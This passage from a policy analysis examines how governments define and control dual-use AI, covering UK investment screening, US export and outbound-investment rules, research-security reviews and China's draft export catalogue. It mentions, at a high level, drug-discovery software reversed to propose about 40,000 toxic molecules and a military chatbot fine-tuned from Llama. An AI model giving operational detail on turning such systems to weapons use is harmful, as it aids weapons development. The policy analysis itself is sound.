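The British text refers to the purposes of a company's work, which seems to mean what the AI is designed to do. In practice, companies have looked beyond design purpose. *National Security Regime*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, reports that directors have to judge whether their AI could identify or track things. They must consider its potential as well as its actual abilities, regardless of how the company deploys it or how small a part of the product it is. Many find this difficult, and cautious ones notify to be safe. The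 firm adds that university spinouts often can't tell when they have begun an activity that the rules cover.

Cautious companies thus treated a test of purpose as a test of capability. This is understandable, since a deal covered by the rules is legally void if the buyer fails to notify it. But a criterion that depends on what a system could do loses its main advantage over a capability threshold.

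The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) describes a revision that the government proposed in July 2025. The revision would have excluded companies that use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool, and added companies that develop AI systems if the work produces technology unavailable to consumers, creates or improves AI capabilities, or makes computation faster. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), companies using off-the-shelf AI would no longer have had to analyse whether they track people, objects or events, a question that had caused much of the uncertainty.

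The additions moved away from criteria based on application. They could have covered a company that developed the faster training method without having any use in mind. Some respondents thought the draft was still too broad, and some suggested a threshold of computing power. Others wanted to exempt minor changes to a system, or to limit the rules on testing to sensitive work such as safety tests of the most advanced models.

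In March 2026 the government promised to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, and to exclude routine business use, licensed third-party systems, and certain modifications and tests that companies carry out when they put AI into service. In 2021 it had believed that the wording already left out companies that merely buy AI. The UK Government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* acknowledged that the precise definition was unfinished. According to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, the changes still awaited legislation at the end of September 2026, so it is unclear how much of the three-purpose test will survive.

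The new wording may not change the volume of work much. Taylor Wessing quotes an official estimate that the whole revision will lead to between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year. In 2025–26 officials reviewed 1,220 notifications from all sectors and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), cleared 95.6 percent without further action. They called in the other 4.4 percent, about 54, for detailed scrutiny. The government issued nine final orders that year, only one of which blocked a deal.

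These figures mean precision is low, but a false alarm usually means filling in a form and waiting up to 30 working days. That is tolerable for a takeover, which takes months anyway, but it would be a much heavier burden on a researcher who wants to send a colleague new results every week. The figures also don't measure how well the AI definition works. RUSI does not list AI among the prominent sectors in called-in cases, which may mean that AI deals are mostly harmless or that the worrying ones also count as defence.

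### Weapons uses that the law already covers

A government may not need to define AI to control its most dangerous uses. Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export administration, argue that people debating new controls on AI have neglected the existing catch-all rules, according to a summary in WTTL, a trade publication. Officials created these rules in the early 1990s for widely available goods that could help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The rules cover any commodity, software or technology subject to American jurisdiction, so they can cover a language model such as GPT-4 if the exporter knows that it will help someone develop, produce or use such weapons.

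Criteria based on application are the clearest answer to the objection that every control is either too narrow or too broad. A rule of this kind doesn't mention any technique, so it can't go out of date when techniques change. It also doesn't restrict a hospital's order. CSET's 2020 recommendations likewise relied on extending controls on end uses and end users.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same idea to the inputs of AI. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that catch-all controls may apply to advanced chips used to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the licence requirement depends on "knowledge" of the model's forbidden use or user. Whether a shipment of chips needs a licence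 can therefore depend on the purpose of a model that doesn't yet exist.

The weapons rules don't cover ordinary policing or surveillance, and military end-use controls apply only to certain countries. Most published software falls outside the regulations, so a catch-all control does little to restrict a model that anyone can download.

### How much work separates the two uses

Suppose a government permits one use of a system and forbids another. If a rival can freely obtain the permitted version, a control on the forbidden one can cost the rival no more than the work of converting it. A rough measure of how firm the line is would therefore be

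firmness = cost of adapting the permitted system / cost of building the forbidden system from scratch

When the fraction is near 1, the permitted system gives a rival almost no head start and the application-based line works well, but a rival already has nearly everything it needs when the fraction is near 0. For a trained model, the numerator is mostly the cost of fine-tuning, including collecting suitable examples. That cost was probably substantial in the European test of target detectors, because labelled military footage is scarce. Three other cases are less reassuring.

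In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* an experiment with their own drug-discovery software. The software proposes new molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical warfare agents, but the researchers did not make any of the compounds.

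The software was designed for medical use, and its training data would not have looked suspicious, because a company that wants safe drugs has to predict which molecules are poisonous. Switching the software to designing poisonous molecules took very little work, at least for the people who had built it, so a control based on intended use would be weak. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon takes much more work. Someone has to make the compound, which requires skill, equipment and ingredients, and governments already control many of those.

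In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a model for military intelligence and question answering that Chinese researchers had described in a paper that June. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The team built ChatBIT by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, a language model whose weights Meta had released, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

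The earlier formula for training compute gives an idea of the effort. If each record had 500 tokens, which is a guess, one pass through all of them would take

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) ≈ 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP

One A100 chip could do that in about three and a half hours at full speed. Meta had trained the original model on at least a trillion tokens, so each pass over the military records took at most about one twenty-thousandth as much computing. Collecting the records surely cost more than the computing.

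Meta's licence forbade military use, which is an application-based criterion in a private contract. The company called the use unauthorised but had no practical way to prevent it. Joelle Pineau, then a research executive at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were a drop in the ocean and questioned what the researchers had achieved with them. If she was right, the fine-tuning added little, and most of what ChatBIT could do came from the free model. The episode would then be less alarming as a military advance, but a control on the adapted version would also have withheld very little.

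A company sells a system that unlocks an office door when it recognises an employee. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system compares that list with the ones stored for staff. A police force could store lists for political opponents instead and point the cameras at a street. This change requires no fine-tuning, so the line between the two uses has almost no firmness by the measure above.

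However, the two uses don't need the same accuracy. If the system wrongly matches two different people with probability p, the expected number of false matches is roughly

p × (faces seen) × (faces stored)

If the chance p of a false match is one in a million per comparison, an office that checks 2,000 entries a day against 500 staff makes a million comparisons and gets about one false match a day. A city that checks a million faces a day against a list of 10,000 people makes 10 billion comparisons and gets about 10,000 false matches. Street cameras also capture people at a distance and from the side, while an employee entering the office stops and looks at the lens.

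A surveillance network therefore needs better performance than a door system does, much as a missile needs a better gyroscope than a ship. SIPRI's proposed list entry for face recognition, with technical parameters, might use this difference to leave modest door systems uncontrolled. Its weakness would be that airports and phone makers also want excellent accuracy. A supplier may also find it cheaper to put its best network into every product, in which case the office would get a surveillance-grade version it doesn't need. The police could also require a closer match before the system raises an alarm, but they would then miss more of the people they are looking for.

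In the British definition, the office system and the police system both identify people. They differ only in their end use, which the company that sells the door lock may never learn.

### Hidden purposes and unknown recipients

A developer can evade an application-based criterion by lying about the application, for example by describing a targeting system as "object detection" in every document an inspector is likely to see. But the training data is still evidence of what the system does, because a good tank detector has to be trained on pictures of tanks. Contracts, customer requests and test reports provide more evidence, and deceiving a licensing authority is a crime in many countries. Concealment is therefore risky for an established company with employees who might talk, but these risks do much less to deter a front company abroad.

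The seller of a general-purpose model can truthfully describe it as a product for any purpose, and the buyer can fine-tune it for military use after delivery, so neither has to lie. Regulators can still control the adapted version and its end use without restricting the thousands of other customers. But ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Meta's Llama, suggests that such controls may achieve little when the original model is free to download.

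A hosted model offers more control because the recipient never gets the weights. The company that runs the model sees each request, so it can enforce a use-based criterion by refusing forbidden requests as they arrive. Fable's classifiers did this imperfectly because they had to infer the purpose from the request.

Otherwise, enforcement depends on knowing who the recipient is. Under American export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an exporter can't escape liability by refusing to look. Regulators can also make it harder to claim ignorance. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the May 2025 statement put companies that rent out computing power on notice that customers based in China may be training models for military intelligence. The government may therefore treat such a company as having known.

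The record with hardware is discouraging, even though chips are physical goods that have to cross a border. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites a *New York Times* report that the Chinese army sought advanced Nvidia chips both before and after the United States restricted them. Procurement documents linked the purchases to units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games, all of which are easy to classify as end uses.

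Models and data usually cross borders electronically, where authorities see far less than they do of physical goods. SIPRI expects enforcement to need special methods, such as audits with digital forensics, and notes that some researchers don't realise they are exporters. Guidance and training can help those researchers, but neither would help with openly released weights, because once a model is public, authorities have no order to inspect or customer to question.

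## Judging research before it has an application

A researcher with an idea for training networks faster may have no product, customer or particular use in mind, so an official reviewing the idea would have no purpose to check and no model to test. The maker of a face-recognition system, by contrast, can explain what it does and who ordered it.

### Why field labels fail

When an agency doesn't know how research results will be used, it could fall back on the name of the field and require extra checks on every proposal in "machine learning." But this rule is based on a method, and it would separate sensitive from harmless work about as badly as the hypothetical neural-network rule, which covered 80 percent of the harmless papers.

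Field labels are also easy to change. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, discusses a matrix of critical technologies that the Department of Energy keeps for its national laboratories. Experts there mark research topics as green (not sensitive), yellow (possibly sensitive) or red (in need of extra protection), and revise the marks at least once a year. Researchers can present some work as either robotics or AI, and only one of the two labels brings additional controls.

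Narrower labels help less than one might expect. JASON finds that even quantum sensors, a small part of quantum research, include gravity meters, precise clocks and other devices that differ in their security implications and stage of development. Similarly, in AI, "object detection" is much narrower than "machine learning", but it still covers detecting both litter and tanks. JASON concludes that a list detailed enough to pick out the sensitive projects would be too unwieldy to maintain.

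Agencies can instead judge the people or the project. Since June 2023 the Defense Department has reviewed the foreign ties of the researchers it funds, whatever their subject. Judging the project is harder, because someone has to predict what the results will lead to.

### The four conditions of 1982

The Corson panel, which found that open science had contributed little to Soviet gains in technology, nevertheless thought that a few "gray areas" of unclassified university research might need limits. These were fields in which discoveries quickly became products, such as parts of microelectronics. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel recommended no restrictions at all unless a technology met four conditions together:

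1. It is developing rapidly, and basic discoveries soon lead to applications.
2. It has a clear and direct military use, or it is dual-use and concerns methods of making things.
3. The Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage from it in the near term.
4. Nobody outside the United States could supply the information, except friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel gave two examples of research that should stay unrestricted. Work on monoclonal antibodies, proteins that bind to one chosen target, was advancing fast but seemed to have no important military use. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but was advancing too slowly to give anyone a sudden advantage.

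The reference to production reflects the panel's view that practical know-how matters more to a rival than published science. A factory can do little with a scientific principle without the "recipe", the series of steps that turns it into a product. People usually learn a recipe by working alongside those who know it rather than from a paper or a short conversation.

The permitted restrictions were therefore mild. According to the National Academies, an agency could bar citizens of named countries from working on a government-funded project, but should not try to keep them out of buildings or classrooms. It could also have 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but could not stop publication unless it classified the work.

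### AI research under the four conditions

AI research clearly meets the condition on speed. A new training method can enter a commercial model within months.

AI research partly meets the panel's condition on military use. Some projects, such as recognising tanks in radar images, have a direct military application. A general training method has no particular military application, but it is dual-use and arguably a production technique, since developers use it to produce models. The panel was thinking of factories, however. In AI, much of the method can be published as code with the paper, which weakens the panel's reason for worrying more about visitors than about publications. Some know-how still isn't shared this way, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together for months.

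Few papers meet the condition on military advantage, even with China in place of the Soviet Union. A better training method might improve a rival's next model, which might then improve many military tasks a little, but it is hard to show that the result will be both significant and near-term. This judgement could change as AI development gets faster, because a method published in spring might be used by autumn in a model that is very good at hacking.

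Published AI research almost always fails the condition on sources. Chinese laboratories develop and publish their own training methods, and secrecy about a method may not last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, without explaining its training in detail. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described much of its method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, so the discovery may not have been fully independent. The Corson panel had expected something like this, because it thought the most important fact about a technology was probably that it existed. Once other governments knew that, they could invest in the technology with confidence.

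| Condition | Published university work on training methods | Secret training methods at leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid development, quick application | Met | Met |
| Direct military use, or dual-use and related to production | Arguably met | Arguably met |
| Significant near-term military advantage | Rarely met | Possibly met |
| No other uncontrolled source | Not met | Met until a rival finds or steals the method |

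Because a technology has to meet all four conditions, nearly all academic AI research stays unrestricted. The panel intended this result for universities in 1982, but did not design the conditions for companies, where much of the most advanced work on training now takes place.

### JASON's case for judging projects

Congress asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of fundamental research, to list all the openly published research capabilities it funded that might affect foreign military operations. NSF asked JASON how to draw up the list, and JASON advised against trying. Projects within the same narrow field can carry very different risks, so JASON recommended judging each project when a researcher proposes it. The researcher would assess the proposal first, because nobody else understands it as well, and an NSF officer would check that assessment with help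 from security specialists.

JASON's test of application begins with the project's purpose. A technology should count as sensitive only if it is particularly suited to a military use and sufficient for it. A very precise clock, for example, would also have to be small and need little power. Reviewers should also weigh civilian benefits. A new seismic monitor might reveal another country's weapons tests, but it might also help people prepare for earthquakes.

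JASON measures maturity with technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from basic research at level 1 toward practical use at higher levels. It found that ideas at levels 1 and 2 usually change, even when a military use seems obvious, and that researchers can demonstrate real security significance only at about levels 5 and 6. One example is invisibility cloaks, made from materials that steer light around an object. Large cloaks proved unworkable, but the software and manufacturing methods behind them helped engineers build antennas for 5G phones. If the research had been secret, the antennas might have come later, and the failed idea might have received funding for longer because fewer critics would have seen it.

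The main test is whether a project would have a "direct and predictable" effect on national security. JASON calls research sensitive if it could feasibly develop such an effect, and highly sensitive if releasing information about it would already have a significant, direct and predictable effect.

For sensitive research, JASON suggests mitigations such as more frequent reports, better computer security or a change in the project's scope. The work keeps its legal protection as fundamental research. Highly sensitive research may need controls such as approval before publication, which end that protection.

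Reviewers should also consider which country is ahead in the field. JASON thinks controls make most sense when the United States has a definite lead. If two countries are "neck and neck", controls may slow American researchers more than they slow their rivals. JASON adds that controls are unlikely to stop a determined country of similar strength.

JASON says little about AI in particular. It cites AI and large language models as cases in which civilian companies develop what armed forces later need, and notes that China includes AI in its programme for combining military and civilian research. It proposes no separate test for AI, and its maturity test suits hardware better. JASON relies on the large investments needed to turn an early concept into a working technology as a natural barrier. But a better training method may require changes to only a few files of code. Trying it in a very large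 model is expensive, but a company already planning to train such a model has budgeted for most of the cost.

### From project review to a ban on partners

NSF largely accepted JASON's advice at first. *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024), published by NSF, set out a decision tree with three branches. Two cover people's foreign positions and funding and anything they failed to disclose. In the third, a team of five or six considers whether a project raises foreseeable national security concerns. NSF planned to start with quantum research in fiscal year 2025 and add other key technologies later.

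In *Getting to 'Yes'*, Zhang (2024) reports that Rebecca Keiser, NSF's research security chief, said the pilot aimed to reduce risks while still funding the work, since rejected researchers might look for money elsewhere. Some cases were obvious, such as a quantum computer able to break standard encryption, but the possible applications of most early-stage research were much less tangible.

Keiser was "very nervous" about reviewing every grant this way. NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and funds more than 11,000. If six people each spent two hours on every funded project, the reviews would take 132,000 hours, or about 73 years of full-time work for one person. Kelvin Droegemeier, a former White House science official, said applicants would probably word their proposals to avoid a closer look, and any worrying features might appear only in annual reports, which get less scrutiny.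 Judging projects therefore doesn't fully remove the relabelling problem JASON found in field lists.

In July 2026 NSF announced a much simpler rule. Starting in fiscal year 2027, its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* bars researchers from using NSF grants to work with organisations on US restricted-party lists or with their employees. NSF had decided that mitigation was "not sufficient" for such projects. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban, amid pressure from House Republicans to curb academic ties with China. *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (SEJ, 2026) quotes a report that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions.

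Under this rule, a joint project on bird migration and one on missile guidance are treated the same if the partner is on a list. The rule is easy to apply, since a university only has to look up a name. It also fits the Corson panel's belief that know-how passes between people who work together. But the same partner can still read about a method once it is published. In December, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial grant proposals. Research organisations still warned that the limits on partnerships could discourage work that benefits the United States.

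According to Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance*, NSF may still review projects in critical and emerging technologies for foreseeable security concerns.

### The Turing Institute's case for more protection

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is more worried about leaving AI research open to rivals. Its security centre led a 2025 report on British AI research with co-authors at Cardiff University, whose *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) summarises the report. They considered this research a particularly high-priority target for hostile states. They found that awareness of the risks varied across universities, and that researchers had too few incentives to follow the government's security guidance.

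ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* lists several reasons AI research attracts such states: sensitive data, the chance to reverse-engineer new methods, and models that someone could use to cause harm. Even protective research can help an attacker. A stolen tool for detecting misuse of AI, for example, could show the thief how to avoid detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* adds that the data used to train a model could give a foreign state insight into defence planning.

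The Turing Institute wants standardised risk reviews before researchers publish AI work, according to Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security*. JASON would review a proposal before the work begins. A reviewer has better evidence just before publication, because they can see what the method does. But by then colleagues and visitors may already know the results, and a researcher who has spent three years on the project has more to lose from a refusal.

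Many of the institute's examples involve theft of data, tools or unpublished work. They are good evidence for securing laboratories, which JASON also favours for sensitive projects, but weaker evidence for withholding papers. Reviewing papers before publication doesn't stop hackers, and states don't need to steal research they can already read.

### Three proposals

Suppose that three university teams apply for grants.

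One team wants to reduce the computation that attention requires. In a standard transformer, attention compares every piece of the input with every other piece, so an input of 100,000 pieces requires 10 billion comparisons. The team hopes to compare each piece with only the 2,000 most relevant ones, which would cut the number fiftyfold, to 200 million. It has tried this on a small language model.

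Another team is building a detector for small moving objects in infrared video. A distant drone may fill only a few pixels, so the detector follows faint spots across many frames to tell objects from noise. The team has tested it on recordings of birds and hobby drones. Airports could use it to prevent collisions, and air defence units to find drones and missiles.

The last team is training a model to predict what a protein does from its sequence of amino acids. Such a model could help chemists find enzymes that break down plastic, or help doctors understand a genetic disease. Someone might also use it to search for more potent toxins.

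| Test | Cheaper attention | Infrared detector | Protein function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corson: rapid development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corson: military use or production | Arguably, as a production technique | Yes, in air defence | Perhaps, if it also designs proteins |
| Corson: significant near-term advantage | Hard to show | Possible, if it is far better than published detectors | Unlikely |
| Corson: no other uncontrolled source | No | No | No |
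| JASON: application | None in particular | Partly military | Mostly medical and industrial |
| JASON: maturity | Low | Moderate | Low |
| JASON: direct and predictable effect | No | It could develop one | Only if the work turns to toxins |
| Likely result under JASON's tests | No restriction | Mitigations | No restriction, or a change in scope |

The Corson conditions do not restrict any of the three proposals, because researchers elsewhere work on the same problems. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, for instance, have published a data set for finding small infrared targets.

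JASON's tests separate the proposals better. The infrared detector has a clear route to a weapon system, so reviewers would probably call it sensitive. They might ask for regular reports, and might consider controls if the team began to use recordings from military sensors. Air defence needs a good camera and a fast processor as well as the detector, just as JASON's clock has to be small as well as precise.

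The risk from the protein model depends heavily on its data. Reviewers could ask the team to leave out toxins, which would narrow the project but have little effect on most medical research. They should probably be less confident than the Corson panel was about antibodies, because a drug company's software quickly produced thousands of toxic candidates when its developers reversed one goal. The Corson conditions would give reviewers little help, because they cover only the military advantage a rival state might gain, not the danger from a terrorist group.

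The attention proposal needs only a sentence or two of explanation to pass JASON's tests. But if the method works, it could make language models cheaper for every laboratory, company and army that uses them, including a rival's.

### Large effects by indirect routes

A simple sum shows how such a proposal can matter most and still look harmless. Let vᵢ be what a rival would gain in one use of the research, and pᵢ the probability of that gain. The rival's expected total is

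R = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

Suppose the infrared detector has a 50 percent chance of giving a rival 100 units of advantage in air defence. Then R is 50. The attention method has a 50 percent chance of giving 1 unit in each of 1,000 uses, so its R is 500. A reviewer who wants a direct and predictable effect will look for one large term in the sum. The largest term is 50 for the detector and 0.5 for the attention method, so the reviewer flags the detector, even though its total effect is a tenth of the attention method's.

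JASON's tests therefore miss general advances, partly because JASON limited its advice to national defence and set economic security aside. Much of what a country gains from cheaper AI is economic. JASON does allow for rare cases in which early research has exceptional security significance, but a reviewer would have to recognise such a case in advance. The attention proposal shows why that is difficult. If attention takes up 40 percent of the computing on long inputs, cutting that computing by a factor of 50 reduces the total to 60.8 percent of what it was. On short inputs, where attention takes up a much smaller share, the saving may be negligible. Many such ideas also fail in large models, so a reviewer who flagged every promising one would mostly flag ideas that fail.

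Missing a general advance is a mistake only if restricting it would have done more good than harm. Let H be what the home country would gain from the method if it stayed open, q the share of the rival's gain that a restriction prevents, and c the share of the home country's gain that it destroys. If officials give equal weight to a unit on either side, a restriction is worthwhile only when

qR > cH

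Doubling the number of uses doubles both R and H. Breadth alone is therefore no reason to restrict a method, however large its effects.

Suppose that the rival's gain, R, and the home country's gain, H, are both 500 units, and that the method brings steady gains for 24 months, until something better replaces it. A rival who needs 3 months to find a substitute loses an eighth of its gain, or 62.5 units. If secrecy keeps other researchers at home from using and improving the method, and this reduces the home country's gain by a fifth, or 100 units, the restriction does more harm than good. If the rival needs 12 months, it loses 250 units and the restriction is worthwhile.

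The balance also depends on how much officials value a lead. In the 3-month case, they would favour the restriction if they weighted a unit of the rival's gain more than 1.6 times as heavily as a unit at home. Anyone who regards general capability as the decisive strategic asset would probably weight the rival's gain far more heavily than that. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real method, so the calculation can't show whether the restriction is justified, only what the two sides disagree about.

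The Corson panel thought openness was usually beneficial, and called this policy "security by accomplishment". Its best example was the transistor, a very general technology. The free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries, and the panel credited it with their later lead. But the panel's argument depended on American industry turning new science into products faster than the Soviet Union could. That assumption is much less safe with China, which JASON describes as a peer competitor that directs civilian research towards military needs and restricts the flow of information out of the country. DeepSeek's progress in reasoning models also suggests that Chinese companies can put new methods to use quickly.

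The stakes in research on methods may be rising too. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, reports that the Turing Institute's security centre expects future breakthroughs to come from combinations of techniques and specialised models rather than from larger models alone. If so, a rival gains more from good ideas, and a country can't protect its lead just by controlling chips. But withholding any one technique may then also do less to hold a rival back.

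The case for restricting the university's attention method is weak. Other groups are working on the same problem, so a rival would probably not wait long for a substitute, and secrecy would cut the team off from the researchers most likely to improve its work. The case is stronger for a method that a company already keeps secret. Others in the country already lack access to it, so protecting it does the country little further harm, and a rival without it may be delayed by many months. Neither the Corson conditions nor NSF's grant reviews would normally apply to that company, which most needs protection against theft.

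## Rules that combine several criteria

A government could combine a computing-power threshold with an application-based criterion in one rule, since each covers systems that the other misses. The threshold misses a small model that detects tanks, and the application-based criterion misses a general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to military use. The United States has combined the two for investments in foreign AI companies, and China has proposed a similar combination for its exports.

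### Either test or both

Suppose that two tests each catch 60 percent of the sensitive papers in a field and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Suppose also that they are independent: among sensitive papers, those that one test catches are no more likely than the rest to fail the other, and the same is true among harmless papers. A rule could restrict a paper if either test catches it:

r = 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84 and f = 1 − (1 − 0.1)² = 0.19

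Or it could restrict a paper only if both do:

r = 0.6² = 0.36 and f = 0.1² = 0.01

In the invented field of 100 sensitive and 9,900 harmless papers, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Sensitive papers caught | Harmless papers caught | r/f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 60 | 990 | 6 | 5.7% |
| Either test is enough | 84 | 1,881 | 4.4 | 4.3% |
| Both tests are needed | 36 | 99 | 36 | 26.7% |

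Requiring both tests gives much better precision but lets 64 of the 100 sensitive papers through. Accepting either test catches most of them but raises nearly twice as many false alarms as one test alone. The choice again depends on h, the harm averted by catching a sensitive paper relative to the harm done by flagging a harmless one. One test alone is never the best of the three rules. Requiring both is best if h is between 2.75 and about 37, and accepting either is best above that.

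So far, combining the tests has only traded recall for precision. Adding a third independent test of the same quality can improve both. A rule that restricts papers flagged by at least two of the three tests would restrict about 65 of the sensitive papers and 277 of the harmless ones. It would catch more sensitive papers than one test does, with fewer than a third of the false alarms.

All this assumes that each test adds information. Combining two tests that always catch the same papers changes nothing, even if the tests are worded differently. When meeting either test is enough, the drafter wants tests that miss different sensitive papers. If the two tests overlapped on only 20 percent of the sensitive papers, together they would catch all of them. When a paper must meet both tests, the drafter wants tests that raise different false alarms.

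Combining tests doesn't help if no technical feature separates sensitive from harmless work. In that case, a test that catches 60 percent of sensitive work also catches 60 percent of harmless work. If two such tests are independent, a rule that requires either one catches 84 percent of both kinds of work, and a rule that requires both tests catches 36 percent, so r/f stays at 1. A combined rule therefore escapes the dilemma only if at least one of its tests tracks use or power.

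### The American rule on outbound investment

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect in January 2025. It restricts American investment in companies tied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on certain chips, quantum technology or AI. The worry is that American investors bring managerial help and contacts as well as money. The rule bans some AI investments and allows others if the investor reports them.

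| Test | Investment forbidden | Investment must be reported |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The system is designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or the company intends it for such use | The system is designed for such use but not only for it, or the company intends it for cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots |
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 operations |
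| Training compute, mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^24 operations | No separate number |

Meeting any one test in a column is enough. This is useful because the use test and the compute test miss different cases. A compute test alone would miss ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot. Its base model had 13 billion parameters and at least a trillion tokens of training text, which comes to about 7.8 × 10^22 operations by the formula C ≈ 6ND, too few even for the reporting duty. But if a private company had built ChatBIT, its military purpose alone would have barred Americans from investing in the company. A rule that applied only to systems with both a military use and a large training run would have allowed the investment.

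The compute test is meant to catch general-purpose models with no declared military use, but the tier that forbids investments worked poorly at first. DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Chinese model that most alarmed Washington in the rule's first month was therefore at a third of that tier's threshold. An American could have invested in its developer and would only have had to report the deal, unless the company also intended some forbidden use.

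The reporting tier makes up for part of this. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which runs on a good home computer, took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, so a Chinese company that trained a similar model would be above the reporting line. At that level the rule covers many harmless companies, but it requires a form rather than stopping the deal. The forms show officials which companies attract American money, which helps them decide whether the forbidden tier is set at the right level.

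The biological threshold also depends on the type of training data. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10^23 operations. An investment in its developer would have to be reported but would not be forbidden. The drug-discovery software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules almost certainly used far less computation than any of these thresholds. Only the use test could have covered it, but its declared use was medicine.

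An investor has to find out a company's intentions and its training compute, both of which the company may prefer to keep quiet. The rule requires a reasonable and diligent inquiry, which means asking questions, seeking contractual assurances and checking public information. A start-up that hasn't yet trained its first large model can truthfully give a reassuring answer about compute.

Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence act. The statute extends the restrictions to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government, and adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies covered. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new regulations, and could use them to revisit the compute thresholds, which date from 2024.

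### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). The catalogue already contained the short entries on recommendation algorithms and AI interfaces from 2020. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. Comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December.

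The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. *跑不了了,中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, sets out the main conditions in the ministries' annex.

| Technology | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide a service | Prohibited |
| Large models | Trained on "important data" and then used to provide a service | Restricted |
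| Core technology of large models | Any one of: at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability | Restricted |
| Agents | Wholly or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and also high-performing | Prohibited |
| Agents | High scores in any one of planning, teamwork between agents, or use of tools | Restricted |
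| Computing clusters | At least 10,000 accelerator chips, with further conditions on certain networking and management techniques | Restricted |

"Restricted" means an exporter needs a licence. The draft also restricts voiceprint recognition and several kinds of chip design, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

Almost every criterion discussed so far appears somewhere in this list. The data entries use two classes from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, and important data are a step below. Unlike the boxes around T-72 tanks, which reveal a detector's purpose, these classes may not show what a model is for. A model trained on core data might simply forecast demand for electricity. But models can memorise parts of their training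 data, so sending the weights abroad might also send some of that data. The condition protects the data more than the capability, and it is well chosen for that aim.

China's draft export controls treat two steps of hacking differently. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but only restrict exports of AI technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Anthropic's classifiers follow much the same distinction.

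### Agents that plan, cooperate or play games

The agent entries have the most detailed numbers. An agent meets the planning condition if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80 percent accuracy in dividing the task and at least 90 percent success on the steps. The teamwork condition requires at least 60 agents working at once, and the tool condition requires at least 200 outside tools.

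These figures may be less demanding than they look. If an agent had a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, independently of the others and with no second attempts, it would have about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of completing all 20. An agent could therefore count as restricted technology while failing at about seven out of eight long tasks. 荣 expects that the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which write reports and fill in spreadsheets, could all be covered if the companies transferred them abroad or installed them there.

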